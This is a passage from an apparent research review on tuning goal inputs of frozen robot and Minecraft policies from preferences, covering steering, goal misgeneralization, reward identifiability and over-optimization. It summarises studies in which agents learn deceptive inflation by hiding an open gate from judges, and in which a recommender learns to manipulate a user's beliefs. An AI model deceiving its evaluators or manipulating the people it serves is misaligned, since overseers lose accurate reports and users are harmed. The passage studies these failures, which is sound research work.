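The placement of the vectors could matter too. In OpenVLA, PGT adjusts word embeddings, which the model had already learned to act on. π0.5's action expert had never received additional vectors like those in the soft prompt. However, vectors placed only beside the instruction did not help π0.5 either, so adjusting a familiar input is not enough if that input has too little influence on the movements.

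An intervention can harm a good policy even if it doesn't imitate demonstrations. Steering towards a target, for example, can interfere with a movement that the policy would have performed correctly by itself. When Gökmen and colleagues tested π0.5 on familiar goals with reworded instructions, steering reduced success from 96.4 to 84.1 per cent, even though the target was correct. When they changed the goals, steering raised success from 26.0 to 52.1 per cent.

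These results make the strength of the intervention and the signal behind it more plausible causes than competence alone. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of the same 32 vectors on the drawer task, starting from the same values. They would train one by imitation on ten successful attempts, and the other with a preference loss on those successes and ten failures. If only the second copy improved, the signal would be the likely cause.

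### What a frozen policy can produce

Gökmen and colleagues give a formula for the limits of steering. Let p(a) be the original probability density of a sequence of commands a. With fixed strengths α, steering changes it to

p_α(a) = p(a) · f_α(a)

where f_α(a) is a finite factor. If p(a) is zero, the product is zero as well, so steering cannot produce a movement to which the policy gives no probability. PGT's target distribution has the same property, because it too only reweights what the policy already does.

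This limit excludes less than it seems to. OpenVLA gives every possible action token at least a tiny probability, so no sequence of tokens is strictly impossible. For π0.5, Gökmen and colleagues calculated how much steering changed the density of 48 command sequences, and the median change was a factor of about e¹⁶⁷⁵ (roughly 10⁷²⁷). Steering therefore produced many movements that the original policy would never have produced in practice. The formula also assumes a continuous process, while the robot's software uses a limited number of steps.

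Only experiments can show whether a change to the input leads to competent movement. Gökmen and colleagues' method controls where the gripper goes, but the frozen policy still has to grasp and release the object. If the policy has never learned to grasp a particular shape, moving the gripper to the right place won't be enough.

PGT has a stricter limit because it has to find successes by sampling. In one simulated scene, π0.5 was told to pick up the butter at the front but took another object in all 32 attempts, so PGT would have had no success to learn from. Steering with the butter's position as the target succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, which shows that the policy could perform the movement but needed outside information to do so. Demonstrations can also supply such information, as they did for the Minecraft agent with the trident.

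### Attempts on real machines

The number of attempts matters much more on a physical robot than in a simulator. Shodiev and colleagues used 12,800 attempts to train their language model with OpenVLA and 76,800 with π0. If each attempt took one minute, including the time to put the objects back, a single robot running nonstop would need about nine days with OpenVLA and 53 days with π0. Simulation made this many attempts practical, and the successful test on a physical arm suggests that commands learned in simulation can still be useful on a real robot.

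PGT needs only 20 recordings per task, but the number of attempts required to collect them depends on how often the policy succeeds. Collecting ten successes at a 5 per cent success rate takes about 200 attempts on average, as does collecting ten failures at a 95 per cent success rate. At one minute per attempt, improving a reliable robot could therefore take over three hours, and each additional round of tuning would need new attempts.

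Some of those failures may break objects, damage the robot or injure someone. A success label also records only whether the robot finished the task, so PGT would treat an attempt as a good example even if the arm knocked over a glass but still put the bowl in the right place. People could reject such attempts only after they happened.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that robots for hazardous places could learn from simulator data, which would avoid dangerous training attempts. Their robot experiments took place entirely in simulation, so they did not test whether a tuned instruction works on a real arm.

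Other signals can reduce the number of risky attempts. Moletta and colleagues collected some of their cloth-folding demonstrations by letting the policy run while a person stood ready to take over. Gökmen and colleagues learned their steering directions from existing recordings, which required no new attempts. A wrong target would still send the arm to the wrong place. The more accurate version of their method also took 0.52 seconds to compute each set of movements, compared with 0.15 seconds for the policy alone.

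Adapting a robot while it works carries another risk. When Zhang and colleagues updated the latent prompt after every new observation, performance fell sharply. They got better results by collecting a batch of recordings first and then tuning the prompt on all of them. On a real robot, batch tuning would also let an operator test the new prompt in simulation before the robot used it.

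## Tests of what the goal input means to the policy

A tuned vector that makes GROOT collect more wood might represent "get logs" or "hit brown columns", or it might just make the agent hold the attack button for longer. In a forest, all three would produce much the same recordings, so PGT's loss cannot distinguish them.

Zhao and colleagues claimed in 2024 that tuning the goal gives strong interpretability, and in 2026 they called the latent goal a "semantically meaningful control interface". PGT changes only 512 numbers, which makes it easy to say where the agent has changed but not what those numbers mean. The experiments described so far from both versions measure only how well the agent performs. The 2026 version reports no attempt to translate a tuned vector into words or video, blend two vectors, or use one with a second policy. Its tests in unseen scenarios are evidence that the vector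 does not just replay a single route, but they do not show whether it represents the intended object or other features that it might have encoded.

### Reading a tuned prompt as text

OpenVLA's tuned goal is a sequence of word embeddings, so one could replace each with the nearest real word and read the result. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested this way of reading on GPT-2, an early language model. They froze the model and tuned prompts for five classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They also added a penalty that pulled each prompt towards a text unrelated to the task:

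loss = task loss + γ · distance between the prompt and the text's embeddings

With γ = 0.01 and 62 different texts, the nearest words overlapped with the unrelated text by 94 per cent or more on four of the five tasks, and by 86 per cent on the other. Accuracy fell by at most 2.3 per cent compared with prompts tuned without the penalty. One prompt read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet the model used it to sort news articles by topic with 89.2 per cent accuracy. Prompts that read as a correct description of the task did no better than prompts that read as unrelated text.

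Khashabi and colleagues explain that each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors, and that a deep network can respond very differently to vectors in that region. The penalty reduced accuracy less for the largest model (0.2 per cent) than for the smallest (1.2 per cent). Prompts of only four tokens were harder to disguise.

The researchers deliberately pushed the prompts towards the wrong text, so the experiment proves that misleading prompts exist but not that tuning usually produces them. Their existence is enough to make nearest-word readings unreliable as evidence. Khashabi and colleagues leave open whether there is a better way to read prompts. The later robot studies below do not change the result, because they examine how policies respond to instructions and do not try to read tuned prompts.

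Zhao and colleagues changed OpenVLA's embeddings in such small steps that the closest words to the tuned versions would probably still be the original instruction, even if their effect on the policy had changed. GROOT's vector has no vocabulary to match it against. One could look for the video clip with the closest vector, but close vectors need not produce similar behaviour. In OPPO's ablation, for example, some vectors worked well in a space with no clear ordering by quality.

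### Does the policy respond to its instruction?

The meaning of a tuned instruction hardly matters if the policy ignores its instructions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Success rates exceed 90 per cent on the standard test scenes, which are almost identical to the training scenes. When the researchers moved the objects or changed the task, the models failed nearly every time, although π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time on LIBERO-goal with moved objects. In one scene, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The arm made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd", when another product had replaced the bottle, and when the bottle was gone.

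Zhou and colleagues conclude that the instruction contributes little to the policy's decisions. That depends on the scene, as Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They removed the instruction altogether and measured success rates, in per cent, on LIBERO's four sets of tasks:

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
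| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |

In the Goal set, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy without an instruction can do little better than attempt the same task every time. In the other sets, the scene often reveals the task. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a version of π0 that received only a generic command such as "do something" succeeded in 96.2 per cent of attempts on the Object set and 5.4 per cent on the Goal set. LIBERO-goal was therefore a good choice for testing PGT.

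The table also shows why a policy can cope with new wording without understanding it. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0 per cent of Object tasks with changed instructions, where it hardly needs an instruction, but in 53.2 per cent of Goal tasks. A newer model, ABot-M0, succeeded on 83.9 per cent of the changed instructions across all four sets, but *RoboSeed* (2026) cautions that such a score does not demonstrate understanding of all language variations.

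Training data can lead policies to neglect language. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot datasets in which fewer than 2 per cent of instructions were linguistically unique. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts at 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that did.

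### When the instruction and the training disagree

Fang and colleagues also ran a harder test than selecting among familiar tasks, asking for new but feasible tasks in familiar scenes. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent of attempts and the object from the scene's original task in 65.6 per cent. On one set of these tasks, removing the original object raised π0.5's success rate from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, so many of the failures were not due to a lack of skill.

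In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such a policy uses its instruction. They swapped the requested object with another one and recorded where the gripper first closed. Most of the six VLAs they tested almost always went to where the requested object had stood in training. To find out why, the researchers kept the scene as it was in training and asked for a different object. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene, so they were using the instruction to choose a location from training rather than to find the object.

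In π0.5, the instruction can influence the movement along two routes. It can affect how the network processes the image, which helps locate the named object, or it can act on the movement directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn and counted how often π0.5 reached the moved object in 200 attempts:

- with both routes open: 29
- with the route through the image blocked: 0
- with the direct route blocked: 64

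The policy therefore does use the image to find the object, but the direct route often overrides this and pulls the arm towards the old location. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even without the direct route, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict. Strengthening the image's influence and subtracting the direct route's influence raised success on a larger set of moved-object tests from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

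PGT's gains on LIBERO-goal could come from a tuned instruction that helps OpenVLA locate the bowl, or from one that makes it rely on the bowl's usual position. Either would raise the success rate as long as the bowl stays in place. These results also show the limits of decoding a vector, because a network can encode the object's correct position and still send the arm elsewhere.

### Policies that stop following new instructions

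Fine-tuning can make a policy less responsive to its input. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations for each of eight tasks, then changed the object or place named in the instruction for seven of them. For example, after ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, the policy still put blue on green when told to do the reverse. They call this lock-in, either to a particular object ("concept lock-in") or to a particular place ("spatial lock-in").

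To remedy this, DeLock adds a training penalty that keeps the weights of the policy's visual encoder close to their original values. When the policy is used, DeLock also applies guidance like STEVE-1's, which exaggerates the difference between the movement computed with the new instruction and the movement computed with the training instruction.

The table shows the total number of successes on the new instructions. RETAIN is a competing method for training on little data. One of the tasks in the last column changes both the object and the place.

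| Method | New object (60 attempts) | New place (80 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 9 | 3 |
| DeLock without the penalty | 18 | 0 |
| DeLock without the contrast | 50 | 0 |
| DeLock | 55 | 51 |

The penalty accounted for most of the improvement on new objects, but on new places neither part helped on its own. The 51 successes show that the policy trained with the penalty could still perform the movements, although the new instruction alone never led it to do so.

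PGT cannot cause lock-in because it does not change the policy's weights. However, the policy it starts from may already be locked in, in which case the policy never produces a success for PGT to learn from.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

An agent can also learn the wrong target while it acquires its skills. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns ten points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the dangers skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

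This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong target. The reward correctly specified the coin as the goal, but going to the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

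More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), it was enough to place the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined a CoinRun agent and concluded that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. If a frozen policy does not represent the target, no goal vector could reliably direct it there.

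In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.

Minecraft agents make comparable mistakes. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found that VPT attacked and killed a villager in brown clothes standing still under green leaves, apparently because it misidentified the villager as a tree trunk. They call this goal misgeneralization, though it could also be called a recognition error. STEVE-1 started from VPT's weights, so it may make the same mistake even when given a vector that represents wood perfectly.

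### A target inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for targets inside another of Langosco's agents, a mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. They then tested the mouse in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the paths to the cheese and to that corner. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from where the paths split, predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy. The network therefore seems to pursue different targets in different situations.

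About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with ones recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it had been in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than these edits did, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

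This network has no goal input. The cheese appears in its input image, but its attraction to the corner comes from training alone. A policy can therefore have a goal other than the one it is given. In a goal-conditioned policy, such a tendency would compete with the goal vector, much as VPT's learned behavior often overrode STEVE-1's goal until the researchers added guidance. A tuned vector may then work partly by counteracting this tendency rather than by describing the task better.

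### Checks for a tuned latent goal

Four checks would help establish what a vector tuned by PGT represents. Each should include the original vector g₀ as a control, because the frozen policy may behave oddly under any goal.

**Changed objects.** Researchers could tune a vector on oak trees and test it on birches, which have white bark, and on fallen trunks. They should also test it with no trees present. If the agent keeps swinging its axe in an empty field, the vector at least partly encodes the movement rather than its purpose. Some failures would be hard to interpret, since a policy that cannot recognize birches will fail on them with any vector.

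**Conflicting cues.** The most direct test would make the agent choose between cues, as the yellow gem test did. The agent could start halfway between a birch and a brown pillar that yields no wood, with their positions swapped in half of the attempts. If the tuned agent chose the pillar more often than the original agent did, tuning would have strengthened the wrong cue. To test whether the agent remembers a location, researchers could move the trees from their positions in the training scenarios and record where the agent goes first. As in CoinRun, they would need to know how often an agent that ignores the target reaches it by accident.

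**Interpolation between goals.** The formula g(α) = (1 − α)g₀ + αg₁ gives a series of vectors between the original goal g₀ and the tuned goal g₁. If performance collapsed partway, that would suggest tuning had found an isolated vector that happens to work. Steady improvement would be weaker evidence, since a vector that only makes the agent attack for longer could also produce it. Blending a vector tuned for wood with one tuned for hunting would be more informative. Given the vector for a spliced video, GROOT chopped trees in forests and hunted on plains, and a blend of two meaningful goals might produce the same behavior.

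**Transfer to another policy.** If a vector describes the task rather than exploiting one network's quirks, it should also help a second policy that uses the same goal space. STEVE-1 suits this test because its goals come from MineCLIP, which stays the same when the policy is retrained, and retraining takes little compute. Researchers could train a second STEVE-1 from VPT with a different random seed and give it the vector tuned on the first. Ideally they would also test a third, trained from a different starting model, since two policies that share VPT's weights may also share its quirks. GROOT is harder to test because its encoder and policy learned their goal space together. A second GROOT would need a translation between the two spaces, fitted on the vectors that both encoders produce for the same ordinary clips. If the translation worked for new clips but the tuned vector lost its advantage,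 the gain probably depended on the first network.

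## What comparisons of behaviour can reveal about intention

A tuned vector that passed all these checks and clearly represented a goal could still represent the wrong one, because several intentions can fit the same comparisons. A reward function is identifiable if enough data would single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data, for several kinds of data including comparisons of trajectories.

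Suppose an agent starts between a forest and a village, and its attempts go one of two ways. In a forest run, it collects six logs and leaves the village alone. In a village run, it collects two logs and breaks four blocks of a villager's house. The judge's hidden score is

R = w₁ · logs − w₂ · house blocks broken

A forest run then leads a village run by 4w₁ + 4w₂. The lead is 4 both for a judge who cares only about wood (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) and for one who cares only about the house (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), so under the Bradley–Terry model both choose the forest run 98 per cent of the time. More pairs of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum w₁ + w₂ but would never show how it divides between the two weights.

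A different attempt would separate them. In a mixed run, the agent collects eight logs, four of them from the walls of the house.

| What the judge cares about | w₁ | w₂ | Prefers forest run to village run | Prefers mixed run to forest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only wood | 1 | 0 | 98% | 88% |
| Only the house | 0 | 1 | 98% | 2% |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 27% |

PGT learns from the agent's own attempts, so the mixed run may never occur. Further rounds can make it even less likely, because a vector tuned on the first pairs sends the agent to the forest more often. A user who cares about the house would have to start some attempts next to it.

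Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity nearly disappears when judges compare every possible stretch of behaviour and make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The comparisons then determine the reward of everything that can happen. If judges see only complete attempts, some ambiguity remains, but part of it is harmless. For example, a second reward function might add a bonus when the agent enters the forest and subtract it when the agent leaves. The bonus and the deduction cancel over a complete attempt, so they change neither the comparisons nor the best behaviour.

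Judges' mistakes help show how much better one attempt is than another. If people choose one attempt over a rival 73 per cent of the time and another over the same rival 95 per cent of the time, the second has the larger lead. A judge who never errs reveals only the order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show why this matters when luck is involved. For example, a safe action might earn 0, while a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble earns 0.5 on average if a win is worth 11, but loses 0.5 on average if a win is worth 9. An error-free judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the comparisons cannot show whether to gamble. PGT's reward-ranked pairs have the same limitation.

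### Does searching for a single vector help?

PGT searches only among goals that the frozen policy can act on, which probably excludes many odd reward functions that also fit the pairs. A reward model might give higher scores to attempts with a particular colour of sky, if that happened to separate the preferred attempts from the rejected ones. GROOT learned from human play, so it is less likely to have a vector for such a goal.

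But even with the restriction, we can't tell whether the judge cared about wood or the house. Suppose the tuned agent later starts on a treeless plain with a single house. A judge who wants only wood would want the agent to dismantle the house, while a judge who cares about the house would want it left alone. No comparison covered this situation, so the agent's behaviour depends on its original training and on the reference goal where the search began. This helps users whose wishes match the habits of the players in the training videos and harms users whose wishes differ.

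The restriction also hurts if no vector makes GROOT collect wood from trees while sparing the logs in houses.

A search with few degrees of freedom may also favour the simplest difference between preferred and rejected examples. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models of three sizes on preferences between summaries, then measured how well a summary's length predicted the change in its probability. Length was the strongest predictor for the smallest model and for models that stayed closest to the reference model. The researchers suggest that limited capacity makes a model rely on simple features.

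PGT limits how many values are trained and, by stopping early, how far they move. By analogy with the smallest language model, it might learn "stay among the trees" when the user meant something subtler. The analogy is loose because that model had less capacity throughout, whereas PGT still uses GROOT's full network to interpret the scene.

### Do people compare rewards or decisions?

What a comparison reveals also depends on what the judge was comparing. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions:

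regret(τ) = Σₜ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁))

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from situation s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the most it can expect if it takes action a first. If outcomes don't depend on chance, a clip's regret is V* at the start minus the sum of the reward collected and V* at the end.

Suppose clip A starts among trees, where the agent could still collect six logs. The agent takes one log, then wanders off until it could collect only two more, so the clip's regret is 6 − (1 + 2) = 3. Clip B starts on a plain from which the agent could still collect four logs. The agent walks straight to the trees and has collected nothing when the clip ends, but it could still collect four logs, so the clip's regret is 0. A judge comparing total reward would choose A 73 per cent of the time, while one comparing regret would choose B 95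 per cent of the time.

If the judge chooses B and a researcher assumes that the choice reflects total reward, the fitted reward function has to assign more reward to the walk than to the log, even though the walk was only a means of getting logs. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many studies use real human preferences but make this assumption.

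Knox and colleagues tested the regret and total-reward models on a simple game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. They taught online workers the rules and the dollar value of each event, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent on a typical comparison. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. When the researchers learned reward functions from small sets of comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, while with large sets both models always led to near-optimal driving.

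Zhao and colleagues derive PGT's loss from a total score, but the same kind of loss can also be derived from regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the main method for fine-tuning language models on preferences can be derived from either one. It also describes contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly on preferences without modelling the reward.

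PGT's formula suits regret better in one respect, because a trajectory's log-ratio depends only on the actions the agent chose in the situations it met. If two attempts differ only because the last log happens to fall into lava in one of them, they get the same score under any vector. A judge who allows for luck therefore gives PGT more useful labels than a program that counts logs.

Regret and total reward rank two attempts the same way when luck plays no part and both attempts start in the same situation and continue to the end of the task. Researchers using a log counter could therefore reduce the problem by pairing only attempts from the same starting point. Human judges pose a different problem because the regret model assumes that they recognize good decisions, and a newcomer to Minecraft might not.

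### What judges cannot see

Judges may also see only some of the events and fill in the rest from their own beliefs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed what an agent learns from such judges.

Suppose an agent passes through a sheep pen on its way to the forest, and judges watch only a clip from the end of each attempt. A judge values each log at 1 and the loss of the sheep at −4. If the clip doesn't show the gate, the judge assigns probability q to the agent having left it open.

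| What the agent does | Logs | True score | Score the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts the gate off camera | 5 | 5 | 5 − 4q |
| Leaves the gate open off camera | 6 | 2 | 6 − 4q |
| Shuts the gate, then returns to show it | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Shutting the gate off camera is the best choice, but it never gets the highest expected score. If q is below 0.5, leaving the gate open scores highest. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation because the agent's behaviour makes the judge overestimate the result, though the agent need not intend to mislead anyone. If q is above 0.5, the agent scores highest by wasting time to prove that it shut the gate, which they call overjustification.

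They prove that if unlimited feedback of this kind favours a suboptimal policy over the truly optimal ones, that policy must show at least one of these faults. Their analysis extends to DPO, so PGT's similar loss does not protect against them. The frozen policy limits the damage only if it rarely leaves gates open under any goal.

Researchers can try to correct for the judge's limited view by modelling what the judge believes. Training with a correct model of the judge found the best policy in three of four small simulated cases, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. Standard training found it in none. When two events look identical on camera, the judge's answers determine only the average of their values, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each event is, and many pairs of values have the same average.

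It would be simpler to show judges more than the video. Minecraft's software could give them a list of every block the agent broke and every animal that escaped.

### Too much optimization

Pushing a learned reward model's score too high can make the true result worse, even when the labels are good. This is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model, in place of human judges, to label the training data for a second. They then optimized against the second model and tracked the score from the first.

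DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. They trained models on preferences between summaries, with seven regularization strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the results. As the models moved away from the reference, quality rose and then fell. Models with weak regularization often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The following curve, which Gao and colleagues had used for reward models, fitted the results well:

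quality = d · (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

The results also showed that neither the training loss nor the share of preferences a model classified correctly was a good indicator of the quality of its summaries. PGT's check on held-out pairs relies on the loss, so it may not identify the best vector even if researchers divide the trajectories before pairing them.

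All of these models' weights were trained on a fixed dataset, while PGT tunes one input and collects new attempts between rounds, so the decline could be smaller or come later with PGT. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's satisfaction at several points during tuning.

### An assistant that stays uncertain

PGT uses one vector, fixed before the agent starts work. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant keeps inferring the goal from what the person does.

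*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to building houses in a simplified version of Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person sees a plan of the house, but the assistant does not. Both gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and lose one for a mistake.

The assistant's network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure then looks for actions with a high expected reward. Suppose a position should hold either a plank or nothing, and the network gives the plank a probability p. Placing the plank earns 1 if it belongs there and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is 2p − 1. This is 0.6 for p = 0.8 and −0.2 for p = 0.4. In the second case, the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere.

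In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3 per cent. Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three helpers. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

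Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it could infer the mistake and remove other blocks like them. A PGT user who noticed a similar mistake would have to collect new comparisons and tune the vector again.

The study is limited evidence about intention. Participants worked from an exact plan that the experimenters had chosen, so the assistant had to infer a hidden design but not a vague wish. The imitation-trained assistant learned to help from only nine recorded sessions, and the researchers didn't test a method based on preferences.

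AssistanceZero also needs a model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on 18 recordings of five people, combined with planning. Training the assistant took about 8 million simulated steps, but the trained assistant can help with houses it wasn't trained on, while PGT needs a new set of attempts for each task.

PGT could represent some uncertainty about the goal if researchers tuned several vectors from different starting prompts and samples of pairs. If the vectors led to different behaviour near a house, the system could ask the user which one to follow. Agreement between the vectors would be less informative, since they could all share a mistake.

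### Goals and corrections in words

Language can resolve an ambiguity that comparisons leave open. The wood-collecting user could say that the house must stay intact. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes GOOD, a system that keeps a list of possible goals in words. As the conversation continues, a language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest.

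In one version, the model repeatedly compares two sets of goals and judges which better fits the conversation. A set with 6 points from wins and 2 from losses gets an estimated success rate of 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The agent acts on the sets it considers likely enough and can ask about the others.

A multiple-choice test shows that the difficulty lies in generating the correct goal as a candidate. When the candidates included the correct goal, this ranking method always found it, while simpler prompts found it 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When the system had to generate its own candidates, the ranking method was right 33 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that answered directly, which was right 37 per cent of the time. The method can't choose a goal that is missing from the list, just as PGT can't find a goal that no vector expresses.

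Ma and colleagues also tested GOOD on shopping, household and programming tasks. In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents without a list of goals, at a somewhat higher cost. Most of this evidence comes from simulated users and language-model judges. GOOD's much higher interpretability scores are weak evidence, because the scoring penalized any system that didn't display its goals.

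In *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026), the robot asks about unclear requests such as "Place the apples where they belong" and restates the purpose until the user accepts it. Language models then turn the purpose into weighted objectives and formulas that measure how far the robot is from meeting them. An engineer can check these formulas.

People can also explain their reactions to a recording. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a system that represents robot trajectories and comments on them in a shared space. Unlike a choice between two clips, a comment such as "stay farther from the glass" indicates which feature should change and in which direction.

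In a study with ten people and a real robot, the language method received subjective scores 23.9 per cent higher than ordinary comparisons and was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient. When people used comments to improve a trajectory step by step, some were satisfied quickly and others took much longer. The researchers suspect that their set of 32 trajectories didn't contain what the slower group wanted.

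The table sets these approaches beside a single tuned vector.

| Approach | Uncertainty about the goal | Correction | Inspection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGT | None, since it keeps one vector | New comparisons and tuning | Through the agent's behaviour | Hundreds of attempts per task in Minecraft |
| AssistanceZero | Probabilities for each block | The person fixes a block during the task | Predicted plan of the house | Human model and 8 million training steps |
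| GOOD | Ranked sets of goals | The person says what is wrong | Readable list of goals | Extra language-model calls in every round |
| Comparative language | Can guide the choice of the next question | The person comments on a trajectory | Readable comments, but not a readable space | Training the shared space |

PGT's main advantage is that a capable low-level policy can already use its result as input. A readable goal still has to be translated into movements, and some robot policies largely ignore their instructions. The approaches could also be combined. A short conversation could reveal that the user cares about the house, and researchers could then arrange attempts in which wood and the house conflict. Comparing those attempts would tune the vector on the feature that matters.

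### When preferences change

All these methods assume that there is an intention to find. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including by answering questions. In a classic experiment they cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when its description gave the survival rate than when it gave the equivalent death rate. Likewise, asking "Which attempt collected wood better?" might produce a different vector from asking "Which would you rather have in your world?"

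Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Someone who has labelled hundreds of attempts in PGT's first round may therefore judge the second round differently, partly because of what the agent happened to do in the first.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can influence the people they serve. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if exposure made him a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. After three exposures the total is 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of these scores learns to make him a believer.

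A stored vector gives the agent no such incentive after tuning, because neither the vector nor the policy keeps learning from the user's reactions. But it preserves the user's preferences from when they compared the attempts. If the user later befriends the villagers, the agent will treat their houses as before. Carroll and colleagues warn of "reward lock-in", where a system optimizes a person's initial preferences and can hinder later changes that the person would value. A wood-collecting agent with a fixed vector is unlikely to work against such a change, but it won't adapt to it.

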